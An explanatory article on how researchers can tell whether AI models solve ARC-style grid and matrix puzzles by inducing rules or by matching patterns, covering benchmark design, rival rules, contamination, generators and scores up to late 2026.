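# How to tell whether AI models solve abstraction puzzles by inducing rules or by matching patterns

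## The puzzles and the models that solve them

Abstraction puzzles are short reasoning problems in which a solver sees a few examples of a hidden rule and has to apply it to a new case. The classic example is Raven's progressive matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which the test-taker studies an array of geometric figures with one missing and picks the figure that completes it. Letter-string analogies pose similar problems in text (if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to?). Since 2019 many AI researchers have worked with puzzles made of small coloured grids, which require no language and very little knowledge of the world.

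AI models used to fail almost all of these grid puzzles and now solve most of them. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the December 2026 competition results, on a set harder than the original one. How the models arrive at their answers is less clear, because rule induction and pattern matching can produce exactly the same grid. In rule induction, a model infers from the examples a rule that also gives the right output for new inputs, including inputs that look different. In pattern matching, it relies on a resemblance to the examples, or to sequences of steps practised in training, without a rule that would hold for new inputs.

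### One puzzle, step by step

A grid puzzle (researchers also say "task") has two parts. The demonstrations are pairs of input and output grids that all follow one hidden rule. The test input is a new grid, and the solver has to produce its output. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a puzzle in which each input is a single line of coloured cells and each output is just one cell. A made-up puzzle of that type might look like this, with the digits that usually stand for the colours when the solver is a language model:

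| | Input | Input as digits | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | blue, red, yellow | 1 2 4 | red (2) |
| Demonstration 2 | green, yellow, grey, magenta, cyan | 3 4 5 6 8 | grey (5) |
| Test input | yellow, blue, orange | 4 1 7 | ? |

A person will probably notice that red sits in the middle of the first row, check that grey sits in the middle of the second, and answer with a single blue cell. The solver gets neither the rule nor a choice of answers, and must also work out how big the output grid should be.

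Most puzzles need more than this. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains one in *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI*. The solver has to see connected cells as objects, then notice that L-shaped objects turn blue, U-shaped ones pink and h-shaped ones red, whatever their size, position or rotation.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the format in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Grids can be any size from 1×1 to 30×30 cells, with ten possible colours. A puzzle has 3.3 demonstrations on average and usually one test input. The answer counts only if every cell is right. A solver with a 99% chance of getting each cell of a 10×10 grid right, independently of the others, would produce a fully correct grid only about 37% of the time. But a 1×1 output has only ten possible answers, so a blind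 guess will sometimes be right.

Graders can be strict about layout as well. Beger's team followed the usual competition practice and rejected grids that did not come in the requested format. When they regraded the answers and accepted variants, such as rows with brackets around them, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in one setting rose from 60.2% to 72.5%. Most other figures hardly changed, but a difference this large makes it useful to know which convention a reported score follows.

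### What Chollet wanted to measure

Chollet released his puzzles as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. It has 1,000 puzzles, 800 public and 200 private. He created them because he objected to the habit in AI research of treating high skill at a task, such as chess or a video game, as a sign of intelligence.

His objection was that developers can "buy" skill. They can write their own knowledge of a task into the program, or they can train the program on enormous amounts of data. Chollet gives the example of a simple lookup table that stores situations together with good responses, and meets each new situation with the response to the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, the table can play any video game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. It still copes only with situations close to those it has stored, and adding more of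 them does nothing to change that. (The table is about as pure a case of pattern matching as one could build.)

So Chollet proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. If two systems become equally skilled at the same new task, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent. *PotARCin* (2026), a later study of ARC, applies this definition to a single puzzle, where the demonstrations are the experience and the rule the solver infers from them is the skill.

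Several features of the corpus follow from this. Every puzzle is unique, so remembering the answer to one should not solve another. The private puzzles keep developers from working out the solutions themselves and coding them in. Chollet had most of the puzzles made by hand, because someone could reverse-engineer a program that generated them all. The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of the world that people have from birth or acquire very early. People with this knowledge understand that things hold together as objects and that some events look like the pursuit of a goal, can count and compare small quantities, and know elementary geometry such as symmetry, containment and rotation.

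Chollet warned that a thousand puzzles could overlap in their concepts enough for a program to find shortcuts, surface regularities that yield correct answers without the ability he wanted to measure. He called his larger claims for the corpus "highly speculative". He also thought the all-or-nothing score was too coarse. He suggested giving the solver new test inputs for the same puzzle, with feedback, until it answered reliably, and scoring it by how much feedback it needed. This method never became part of the standard benchmark.

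ARC-AGI-2, the March 2025 successor to the original ARC-AGI benchmark, keeps the grids but requires longer chains of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists a wider useful range of scores among its aims, so that the test separates stronger systems from weaker ones. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the fixed puzzles with small game-like environments in which the solver gets no instructions and has to discover the goal by acting (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

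### ConceptARC

Solving one puzzle about counting does not show that a solver can count. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) object that the original corpus has no systematic way to check whether a solver that succeeds with a concept once can succeed with it again in a different form. The corpus is also hard, even for people, so a low score may hide real progress.

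Their own benchmark, ConceptARC, has ten puzzles on each of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", "above and below" and "same and different". Each puzzle has three test inputs, for a total of 160 puzzles and 480 test inputs. (Beger and colleagues call each test input a task, which can confuse anyone comparing the two papers.) Puzzles on the same concept vary a good deal. In one puzzle about sameness, the rule is to keep only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it is to keep lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, it is to compare the two halves of the grid and copy both if they are identical.

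Moskvichev and colleagues made the puzzles easy on purpose, so that a failure is more likely to reflect a missing concept than the puzzle's difficulty. They admit that a few puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, and that a few others can be solved by a shortcut, such as copying the input. They argue that no such shortcut should work across most of a group. That seems fair for a score over a whole group, but a single correct answer could still come from a shortcut.

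### How language models take in a grid

A language model works on text, so the grid first has to be written as text, in a format called an encoding. The standard encoding gives each colour a digit from 0 to 9 and turns each row of cells into a row of digits. Moskvichev and colleagues give the example [2 1 0 1] for a row of red, blue, black and blue. The model splits the text into tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the answer so far.

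When a grid 30 cells wide is written as rows of digits, two cells that touch vertically are about 30 digits apart in the text, so the model has to recover the columns from the row lengths. The digits also have properties that the colours lack. For example, 4 is larger than 1, although the colours they stand for, yellow and blue, have no such order. A model may therefore find regularities in the numbers that the puzzle's author did not put there.

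In the simplest arrangement, the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay fixed while it works on a puzzle. The demonstrations are in the prompt, and the model has to pick up the rule from them as it processes the text. Researchers call this in-context learning. By itself, it has not worked well on these puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers more or less directly, got 14.6% of the ConceptARC outputs right when Beger and colleagues tested it on text.

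Reasoning models also keep their weights fixed, but developers have trained them to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. The experimenter can usually cap the length of this working with a token budget. Beger and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens for models that accept a numerical budget, roughly matching the "medium" effort setting of OpenAI's o3. A model's score on these puzzles depends partly on how much working the experimenter allows. With text input and no tools, for example, o3 scored 68.3% at low effort and 77.1% at medium effort.

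Scores also depend on how many attempts a solver gets. Pass@1 is the share of test inputs solved with a single attempt, and pass@2 is the share solved in at least one of two attempts. If a model has a 60% chance on every puzzle and its attempts are independent, its pass@2 will be 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If it always solves the same 60% of puzzles and always fails the rest, its pass@2 will still be 60%. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, the ARC Prize competitions count two, and Beger and colleagues report one. The number of attempts makes a large difference for people as well. Participants in the study by Moskvichev and colleagues averaged about 91% across the 16 concepts with three guesses, while Beger and colleagues, using data from the same study, put human accuracy on the first guess at 73%. Whether a model is said to have beaten people may depend on which of these figures is used.

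### Vision transformers and test-time training

A vision transformer cuts an image of the grid into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through layers in which every patch can use information from every other. It then predicts the colours of the output grid, usually all at once instead of cell by cell. This method preserves the grid's two-dimensional layout and does not require the colours to have a numerical order.

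But a network that maps one input image to one output image has no prompt to hold the demonstrations, so it usually gets the rule through test-time training, which means adjusting its weights on a puzzle's demonstrations before it answers. The experimenter trains the network on the demonstrations, often adding rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies, and then feeds in the test input. Language models can use test-time training too. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, it was the breakthrough of the 2024 competition, where the best score on the private puzzles reached 53.5%. The 2020 winner, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, scored about 20%.

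Some developers train on many puzzles together. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde built a small transformer that reads grids as sequences of tokens, and trained it from scratch on the public training puzzles and the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Because the same weights have to handle hundreds of rules, each puzzle gets its own task embedding, a learned list of numbers that identifies the puzzle to the network. Information specific to a puzzle's rule may be stored in that embedding, in the weights, or in both. This makes it harder to define "finding the rule" for a model than for a person, who can be asked what the rule is.

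### Performance and competence

Chollet designed the puzzles so that practised skill should not be enough to solve them. But scores depend only on the final grid, so they cannot be used to check whether the design has worked.

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how a subject does on a test, from competence, which is the underlying general ability the tester wants to measure. Beger and colleagues apply this distinction to grid puzzles and point out that a subject can have the ability but score badly, or score well without it. Moskvichev and colleagues saw the first case in people. One participant, who had to copy an object into a rectangle, copied it correctly but also deleted the original, and so scored zero despite plainly understanding copying.

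With machines, the bigger worry is the opposite error, a high score without the ability. We are used to trusting test scores because we know roughly how people achieve them. As Chollet notes, no one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its developers may have supplied the skill directly. Critics object that people who argue this way stop calling a feat intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. Chollet replies that the intelligence lay in the process that produced the program, which for chess was the engineers' work. This is a good reply for chess, but it settles less about a model that works out its answer to an unfamiliar puzzle on the spot, because the dispute is about the model's own process.

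The row puzzle with the missing blue cell shows that a single test grid may not reveal which rule a solver used. Suppose one solver picks the middle cell of the row and another picks the median digit. The digits in both demonstrations rise from left to right, so each solver's rule fits them. On the test input, 4 1 7, the first solver answers blue and the second answers yellow, so only one is marked correct. If the test input had been 2 3 9, both would have answered green and been marked correct.

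## What rule induction and pattern matching each predict

In the row puzzle, "take the middle cell" and "take the median digit" both fitted the demonstrations, so a solver could not be certain which one the author meant. Every grid puzzle has this problem. To tell whether a model found the intended rule, an experimenter therefore has to list the other rules that fit and work out what answer each would give.

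### Why a few demonstrations never fix one rule

*ARC-GEN* (2025) presents programs that produce extra examples of ARC puzzles. It treats a puzzle's hidden rule as a transformation T that turns each input grid s into an output grid T(s). The demonstrations show only what T does to their own inputs.

For example, suppose every grid is a single row of six cells, each in one of ten colours. There are a million possible inputs, and each could have any of a million outputs. Two demonstrations fix the outputs for two of those inputs and leave the other 999,998 open, so 10^5,999,988 different transformations agree with both. A third demonstration divides that number by a million, which still leaves 10^5,999,982.

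Nearly all of these transformations are arbitrary lists that nobody would call a rule. Usually, though, several sensible rules survive as well. Here is a made-up puzzle with two demonstrations, where 0 is the black background and an object is a run of touching cells of one colour:

- 0 2 2 0 5 0 → 0 2 2 0 0 0
- 3 3 3 0 8 0 → 3 3 3 0 0 0

Suppose the author meant "keep the largest object". At least three other rules fit both demonstrations, and they give these outputs for new inputs:

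| Rule | Input 0 7 0 4 4 4 | Input 4 4 0 7 7 7 | Input 4 4 0 7 7 7 0 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest object | 0 0 0 4 4 4 | 0 0 0 7 7 7 | 0 0 0 7 7 7 0 0 |
| Delete the object with the highest colour number | 0 0 0 4 4 4 | 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 4 4 0 0 0 0 0 2 |
| Keep the leftmost object | 0 7 0 0 0 0 | 4 4 0 0 0 0 | 4 4 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Delete single cells | 0 0 0 4 4 4 | 4 4 0 7 7 7 | 4 4 0 7 7 7 0 0 |

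In the first input, the large object has moved to the other side, so a model that keeps the leftmost object gets the wrong answer. The other three rules all give the correct one. The second input separates "keep the largest" from the other three rules, but two of those three still give the same answer. Telling all four apart requires a row with at least three objects, like the last one.

Even then, the list is incomplete. "Delete the smallest object" also fits both demonstrations and gives the same output as the intended rule on 4 4 0 7 7 7. Experimenters can design test inputs to separate only the rules they have thought of.

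Two projects that generate new examples of ARC puzzles, ARC-GEN and the earlier RE-ARC, extend the same puzzle differently. *PotARCin* describes the puzzle: each row of a 3×3 grid contains one grey cell, and the position of that cell determines the row's new colour. ARC-GEN keeps the 3×3 layout. RE-ARC also makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and picks the colour by the region that contains the odd cell. Both versions are consistent with the demonstrations, but a solver would have little reason to guess the wider one. An experimenter who tested a model on the wide grids could mark it down for failing to guess something that the demonstrations never showed.

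### Choosing the simplest rule that fits

People mostly get past this difficulty by preferring simple rules. Beger and colleagues count this preference among the assumptions built into ARC: if a simple combination of basic concepts fits the demonstrations, it is a better description than a complicated one. To make "simple" precise, researchers can write each candidate rule r as a program and measure its length in bits, L(r). The solver should then choose the shortest program that reproduces every demonstration:

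r* = argmin L(r), subject to r(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every demonstration (xᵢ, yᵢ)

We can trust short programs more because there are so few of them. Only about two million programs have 20 bits or fewer. If we treat programs as arbitrary transformations of six-cell rows, each has a one in 10¹² chance of matching two demonstrations by luck, so a lucky match among the two million is very unlikely. Among programs of up to 60 bits, we should expect more than two million lucky matches. A long program can also store the demonstrations themselves, which lets it fit them perfectly without providing any information about other inputs.

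This argument is much weaker for the worked example. A solver who already assumes that one of the two objects stays learns only one bit from each demonstration, namely which object it is. A random criterion would fit both demonstrations a quarter of the time, so if the solver considers sixteen simple criteria, about four will fit both. More demonstrations help only if those remaining criteria select different objects in them. Ten more rows with a large object on the left and a single cell with a higher colour number on the right would eliminate none of the four rules.

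A program's length also depends on the language the solver writes it in. Chollet, who uses shortest programs in his formal definition of intelligence, notes that changing the language alters these lengths only by a constant. For rules as short as these, that constant can determine which rule is shortest. "Keep the largest object" is short in a language that has objects and sizes built in. In plain Python, with the row as a list of digits called x, the instruction `x[4] = 0` fits both demonstrations, because the deleted cell is the fifth in each and Python counts from zero. Replacing the highest digit with 0 takes a little more code, and finding the largest object takes even more. So a solver that works on digits could follow the simplicity criterion and still end up with a rule the author never meant.

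Chollet does not expect the simplest program that fits the demonstrations to generalise well. In his example, the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so one of the shortest programs that fit is "true if x is greater than 0". That program gets the next point, −0.1, wrong, because its label is "true". A longer program gets it right by matching the new point to the nearer of the two stored points and copying its label.

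He turns the idea into a measure of how hard it is to generalise in a task:

GD = H(S | F) / H(S)

F is the shortest program that fits the demonstrations, and S is the shortest one that also handles the test inputs. H(S) is the complexity of S, and H(S | F) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given F. If F already solves the test, GD is 0. If F is `x[4] = 0` and S has to find the largest object, F is almost no help and GD is close to 1. To solve ARC, Chollet suggests choosing among candidate programs by simplicity or by likelihood, perhaps learned from earlier puzzles, and submitting the best three. He allowed three attempts partly because some puzzles might be slightly ambiguous.

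### Predictions that can fail

Once the rival rules are identified, rule induction and pattern matching predict different behavior from a model. The last column of the table lists the main reason each test can mislead.

| Test | If the model induced the intended rule | If the model matched patterns | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Accuracy holds up on inputs that look different | Accuracy falls as inputs look less like the demonstrations or familiar puzzles | Larger or busier grids are harder to process whatever the rule |
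| Recoded symbols | Little change | Accuracy falls when the symbols are unfamiliar | The model may have trouble reading the new symbols |
| Stating the rule | The statement is correct and agrees with the model's own outputs | The statement is vague, wrong or at odds with the outputs | The model may make up a plausible rule afterwards |
| Using the rule in reverse | The model can find an input that leads to a specified output | It often fails, having practised only the forward direction | Some rules are much harder to reverse than to apply |
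| Internal representations | Some internal state follows the rule across different grids, and changing that state changes the answer | The states that drive the answer follow particular colours, positions or layouts | A state can carry information that the model never uses |
| Number of examples needed | Few, with a jump in accuracy once the examples exclude the rival rules | Accuracy climbs gradually with more and closer examples | The model may have practised the same rule in training |

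Tests are most informative when the two accounts predict different answers as well as different scores. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick and the solver only has to count the days. A solver that matches the problem to the familiar riddle will still look for a trick. Nine language models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and in 90.8% of their errors on the altered ones they invented a trick. The models ran without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that work through a problem at length. Even so, the invented tricks are much better evidence of pattern matching than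 the drop in accuracy, which could have occurred because the altered riddles were harder.

The same approach works for reversal. In the worked example, an experimenter could ask for an input that produces 0 0 0 6 6 6. The answer 1 1 0 6 6 6 is right under "keep the largest" and wrong under the other three rules. But 0 0 0 6 6 6 is also right, since a row with only one object does not change, so the experimenter would have to forbid that answer to prevent a model from succeeding by copying the question.

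The useful way to vary the number of examples is to compare adding ones that rule out competing rules with adding ones that don't. Adding 4 4 0 7 7 7 → 0 0 0 7 7 7 eliminates three rules. A model that chooses among rules should gain far more from this example than from several rows like the first two, and should improve on all kinds of inputs. A model that relies on resemblance should improve mainly on inputs that look like the new example.

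Stating the rule seems the most direct test, but being able to state a rule does not guarantee using it. Some psychologists give this test special weight. Hampton (2005), in *Rules and similarity*, argues that "rule" explains little unless it refers to explicit beliefs that control and justify a person's behavior. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, cite an earlier finding that people who can explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistake 798 for an odd number.

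Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule happens to describe. A motorist stops at a red light because of a rule she knows, whereas Newton's laws only describe the planets' orbits. To show that a model follows a rule, a researcher therefore has to find a representation of the rule inside the model and show that it affects the answer. Finding an abstract representation is not enough, because a system can also judge similarity between abstract descriptions. Hahn and Chater think that several weak pieces of evidence can be persuasive when they agree.

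### No rule, an unintended rule, or a slip

A model that gets a test grid wrong may have had no rule, had a rule the puzzle's designer did not intend, or had the right rule but applied it incorrectly. One wrong answer is often not enough to determine which of these happened.

Suppose a model answers 4 4 0 7 7 7 with 4 4 0 0 0 0. Both "keep the leftmost object" and "delete the highest colour number" give this answer. A model with no rule could also produce it by imitating the look of the two demonstration outputs, which have a coloured block on the left and black cells on the right. Testing the model on 7 7 0 4 4 4, with the colours swapped, separates the two unintended rules. Moving both objects to the far right of a longer row removes the layout that an imitator would copy. If the answers keep agreeing with one rule, the model probably has that rule or something close to it. If they agree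 with none of the candidate rules, the model may have no rule, or one that the experimenter has missed.

A model that forms an unintended rule has still formed a rule, but from features that the puzzle's author considered irrelevant. When the demonstrations support the intended and unintended rules equally, it is hard to call this a reasoning error. It still matters in practice, because the model will fail wherever the two rules give different answers. Beger and colleagues found that language models stated such unintended rules. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated one that used colour numbers to sort shapes.

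The answer 0 0 0 7 7 0 suggests a slip, in which the model kept the correct object but lost a cell. Slips should become more common as grids get larger, but they should not affect the rule the model states. They can be frequent enough that a model gets most grids wrong even when it has worked out the rule. When Beger and colleagues showed Gemini the ConceptARC puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 23.5% of them and produced the right grid for 5.8%.

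Correct grids also need careful interpretation, because an unintended rule or an imitation can produce the right answer. Beger's team therefore graded the stated rule separately from the grid. They labelled each rule "correct-intended", "correct-unintended" (it works on the demonstrations but misses the intended idea) or "incorrect" (it fails on the demonstrations). The "incorrect" label covers both faulty rules and statements with no real rule behind them, so it does not necessarily mean that the model had no rule.

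### Whether rules and patterns are opposites

So far, rule induction and pattern matching have looked like two separate ways of solving a puzzle. Psychologists disagreed about whether they are separate long before language models existed, and the answer affects what an experiment can show.

Hahn and Chater argue that applying a rule and judging by similarity are different processes. Someone applying the rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" checks whether an animal meets both conditions and ignores everything else about it. Someone judging by similarity compares the animal with remembered animals in all their detail, and the match can be better or worse. *Rules work on one representation; similarity compares two representations* (2005) also treats them as different kinds of process. If this is right, irrelevant changes to a grid should not affect a rule-following model's answer, while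 a change in the feature the rule depends on should switch it completely.

But Hahn and Chater admit that the two processes can sort items identically. A rule such as "at least two of long legs, angular body and spots" gives the same results as comparison with a typical example. The processes then differ in how a system learns, how easily someone can modify what it has learned, and how it copes with noise. If so, even a large set of correct grids might not show which process a model used, and researchers would have to study its training and internal workings too. Hahn and Chater classify the standard neural networks of their day as neither, because those networks stored no rules or examples to compare a new item with. A language model is harder to classify, because the demonstrations stay in its prompt while it works.

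Others place rules and similarity on a single scale. According to *Rule and similarity as prototype concepts* (2005), a typical rule uses only a few of an object's features, a typical similarity judgment uses the whole object, and most models of how people sort things fall in between. On this view, a rule is a higher-level pattern. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They argue that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, everything a model does is pattern matching, and the useful question is which patterns it uses.

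They tested this by describing invented languages whose correct sentences would be very unlikely in ordinary text. The models got no sample sentences, so familiar word sequences often pushed them toward wrong answers. Each invented rule was clearly followed by at least one model, which is good evidence against the claim that models only reproduce superficial word patterns. It is weaker evidence about grid puzzles, where the model has to find the rule itself. If pattern matching and rule induction lie on a single scale, a yes-or-no verdict on a model makes little sense, and experimenters should report how far from the demonstrations the model still succeeds.

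Marcus (2005), in *Opposites detract*, argues that rules and similarity do not conflict, and that a person may use either or both in the same domain. He rejects both a scale between the two and a strict choice between them. A model could, for example, recognise a familiar kind of puzzle by its look and then work out the exact rule from the demonstrations. Evidence that it recognised the puzzle would not count against its having found the rule, so each needs its own test.

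Another reply to critics of AI models is that people also reason largely by pattern matching, so models shouldn't be faulted for it. Studdiford and Lupyan gave people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios in which some details should not have mattered. In one, coffee is on the table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People correctly answered "colder" 79% of the time, but less than 1% of the time when the coffee was replaced with stew. The models tended to make the same mistakes as the people. In a version of Google's Gemma 4, the researchers also switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Switching off heads that responded to the particular objects made the model's answers less like people's than switching off heads that responded to the abstract relations did.

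This is strong evidence that people are less consistent than is usually assumed when they are contrasted with machines. But people and models don't always fail alike. When Fascendini and colleagues gave their riddles to 100 people, they solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the genuine ones. In Studdiford and Lupyan's study, the most accurate models resembled people less because they avoided common human mistakes.

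Altered puzzles need a human control group because, if people fail them as often as a model does, the failures are a poor reason to rank the model below people. But the human results don't change whether the model found the intended rule. A person who keeps the leftmost object because the kept object happened to be leftmost in the demonstrations has missed the rule too.

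## Choosing tasks the model has not practised

If a model has practised a puzzle, or thousands like it, a correct answer is weak evidence that it can infer rules. Testing it on new puzzles can address this, but even a new puzzle can inadvertently reveal its answer, as researchers discovered with a large set of computer-generated Raven's matrices.

### Networks that never saw the puzzle

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 matrix puzzles made by a program. Each puzzle has eight panels of shapes and a missing ninth, which the solver picks from eight options, so guessing is right 12.5% of the time. CoPINet, a neural network designed for these puzzles, soon scored 91%, while people scored 84%. The test puzzles were all new to the network.

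Hu and colleagues, in *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), trained networks on the answer options alone. Without the puzzle's eight panels, there is no rule to find, so the networks should have scored about 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing among eight options. A standard image-recognition network got 72%, and CoPINet got 94%, slightly more than it scored with the panels included.

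The program that made RAVEN produced every wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct one. If the correct option is a large black triangle, the wrong ones might be a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most of the options are large, most are black and most are triangles, so a solver can find the answer by picking the option with the most common size, shade and shape.

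Hu and colleagues rebuilt the options in a version called I-RAVEN. They gave each of three attributes a second value and used every combination, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options. Half are large and half small, half black and half grey, half triangles and half squares, so none stands out. Networks trained on these options alone got 12% and 14%. CoPINet, given the whole puzzle, got 46%, so it had learned something from the panels, but far less than its original 91% suggested.

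Experiments therefore need a baseline that cannot learn the rule from the demonstrations. Grid puzzles have no answer options, but an experimenter can hide the demonstrations and show the model only the test input. If the model still produces the right output, either the input gives the rule away (a solver can guess that a hole in a symmetrical pattern should be filled) or the model has seen the puzzle before. Simple programs that copy the input or fill it with the most common colour are also useful baselines. A model's score on a set of puzzles means little without these baselines' scores on the same set.

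### What models have practised

The public ARC puzzles have been online with their answers since 2019, so a model trained on text from the web has probably met some of them. The presence of a benchmark's puzzles, or close copies of them, in the training data is called contamination. Not all contamination is improper. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the public training puzzles are meant partly to teach solvers the basic concepts.

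OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that it had used 75% of the public training puzzles to train the version of o3 that the Foundation tested in December 2024. That version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computing. The version that OpenAI released the following April scored 53% at medium effort, and OpenAI said it had not trained this one on any ARC data. But the released model also used less computing, and OpenAI had tuned it for ordinary use as a product, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lower score was due to the lack of practice.

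ARC Prize (2025) reported a stranger clue from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and did not mention ARC or colours. Yet the model wrote in its reasoning "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", using the colours that 3 and 6 stand for in ARC. Two different colours picked at random from ARC's ten would both be right one time in 90. The model is also unlikely to have taken these pairings from elsewhere in computing, since the usual codes for coloured terminal text use 3 for yellow and 6 for cyan.

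This is good evidence that the model had learned about ARC and recognised its format, but much weaker evidence that it had seen the hidden puzzles, because people who write about ARC or publish code for it tend to use the same colour code. ARC Prize believes that this kind of familiarity is helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but it does not know by how much, or whether any developer intended it.

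This can happen without a leak. Chollet and colleagues point out that if the private puzzles are too similar to the public ones, a model that has practised enough public-style puzzles will do well on the private set too. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winners of the 2025 competition had to practise on hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to get 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

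It is hard to say whether such practice counts against a model. People also get better at grid puzzles with practice, and may still have to work out each new rule. But a solver with enough practice can succeed by recognising which familiar rule applies, which is a different ability from inferring an unfamiliar one.

### Hidden puzzles and new ones

The best-known remedy is to keep the test puzzles secret. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The Foundation uses the semi-private set to score commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the developers' servers, so Chollet and colleagues accept that they might leak. The private set is safer because competition entries run on it without internet access. According to the ARC Prize 2026 rules, this excludes systems that rely on a commercial model such as GPT or Claude, so the strongest commercial models can't be tested on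 the more secure set.

Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking whether a second rule fits a hidden puzzle's demonstrations, or comparing a model's wrong answers with the answers that rival rules would produce. A score on a private set is therefore well protected from contamination, but researchers can learn little from it about what kind of rule the model used.

An experimenter who writes new puzzles by hand can do both, at least for a while, but a small set of puzzles gives an imprecise score. With 50 puzzles and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, so a measured score could be ten points off. With 1,000 puzzles the standard error falls to 1.3 points, but few teams could write that many good puzzles. Hand-made puzzles also stop being new to models once developers train on them. ConceptARC came out in 2023, and by the following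 year the team that won the ARC Prize competition was training on it.

### Generators

RE-ARC and ARC-GEN each provide a generator program for each of the 400 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and each program can produce any number of new input-output pairs. A model cannot have memorised the answers to grids that did not exist when it was trained.

The freshly generated inputs still follow old rules, however. A model that has practised a rule may apply it perfectly to new inputs, even if it could never have inferred that rule from three demonstrations. Fresh inputs can show that the model has a rule that holds beyond the published examples, but the experimenter also needs a new rule to show that the model found it on the spot. Generators also produce excellent practice material, and the 2024 winners trained on RE-ARC too.

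Varying the inputs can also make a puzzle unfair. In Mitchell's puzzle, an object's new colour depends on whether it is shaped like an L, a U or an h. If a generator makes three demonstrations and a test input, each with one object whose shape it picks at random, the chance that the test shape appears in none of the demonstrations is (2/3)³, or about 30%. In those puzzles nobody could know the right colour, so even a model that learned everything it could from the demonstrations would usually fail.

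If the generator instead stays very close to the original grids, every puzzle is fair, but the new inputs all look like the demonstrations, so a solver that relies on resemblance will do well. RE-ARC tends towards variety and ARC-GEN towards fidelity, which is why they extended the puzzle with one grey cell in each row so differently. ARC-TGI, a more recent collection of generators, can require a puzzle's demonstrations, taken together, to show everything the solver needs for the test input. In the example above, the generator would reject any set of demonstrations that left out the test shape. It could then vary size, position and background freely, since the demonstrations would still determine the colour.

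### New combinations of familiar steps

Puzzles can also combine familiar parts in new ways. Compositional-ARC, by Mondorf and colleagues (2025), does this with geometric changes to simple objects. A solver might learn separately how to move an object and how to rotate it, then have to do both at once. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. This design makes failures easier to interpret, because if a solver can handle each step separately but fails on the combination, the failure can't be explained by an unfamiliar step.

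Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network of 5.7 million parameters on many such problems, each with its own set of transformations, so that it had to learn how to combine whatever it was shown. It did far better on unseen combinations than o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those language models are now old, so the comparison is a poor guide to current ones. The network's success is still informative, but the researchers had trained it specifically to combine transformations, though not on the particular combinations in the test.

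### Scores up to December 2026

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were both attempts to set tasks that models had not practised, and scores on both started low and then rose quickly. The table gives some scores from the Foundation's official tests and competitions.

| Benchmark | Earlier scores | Scores in November and December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 55.5% in the 2024 competition | 98.5%, best commercial models |
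| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24.0% in the 2025 competition; 37.6%, best commercial model in late 2025 | 91.25% in the competition; 95.8%, best commercial model |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, best commercial model at launch; 7.8% in July | 81.2% with the standard software; 100% with a developer's own settings |

The 55.5% comes from ARC Prize (2024). The team that achieved it did not publish its code, so the figure usually given for that year is 53.5%, the best score among teams that did. The most recent figures for commercial models on the first two benchmarks come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models released up to 20 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the top score on ARC-AGI-2.

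ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the best models. Ten releases from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic since June have scored exactly 98.5%. The few unsolved puzzles may be faulty or ambiguous, which could explain the identical scores, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

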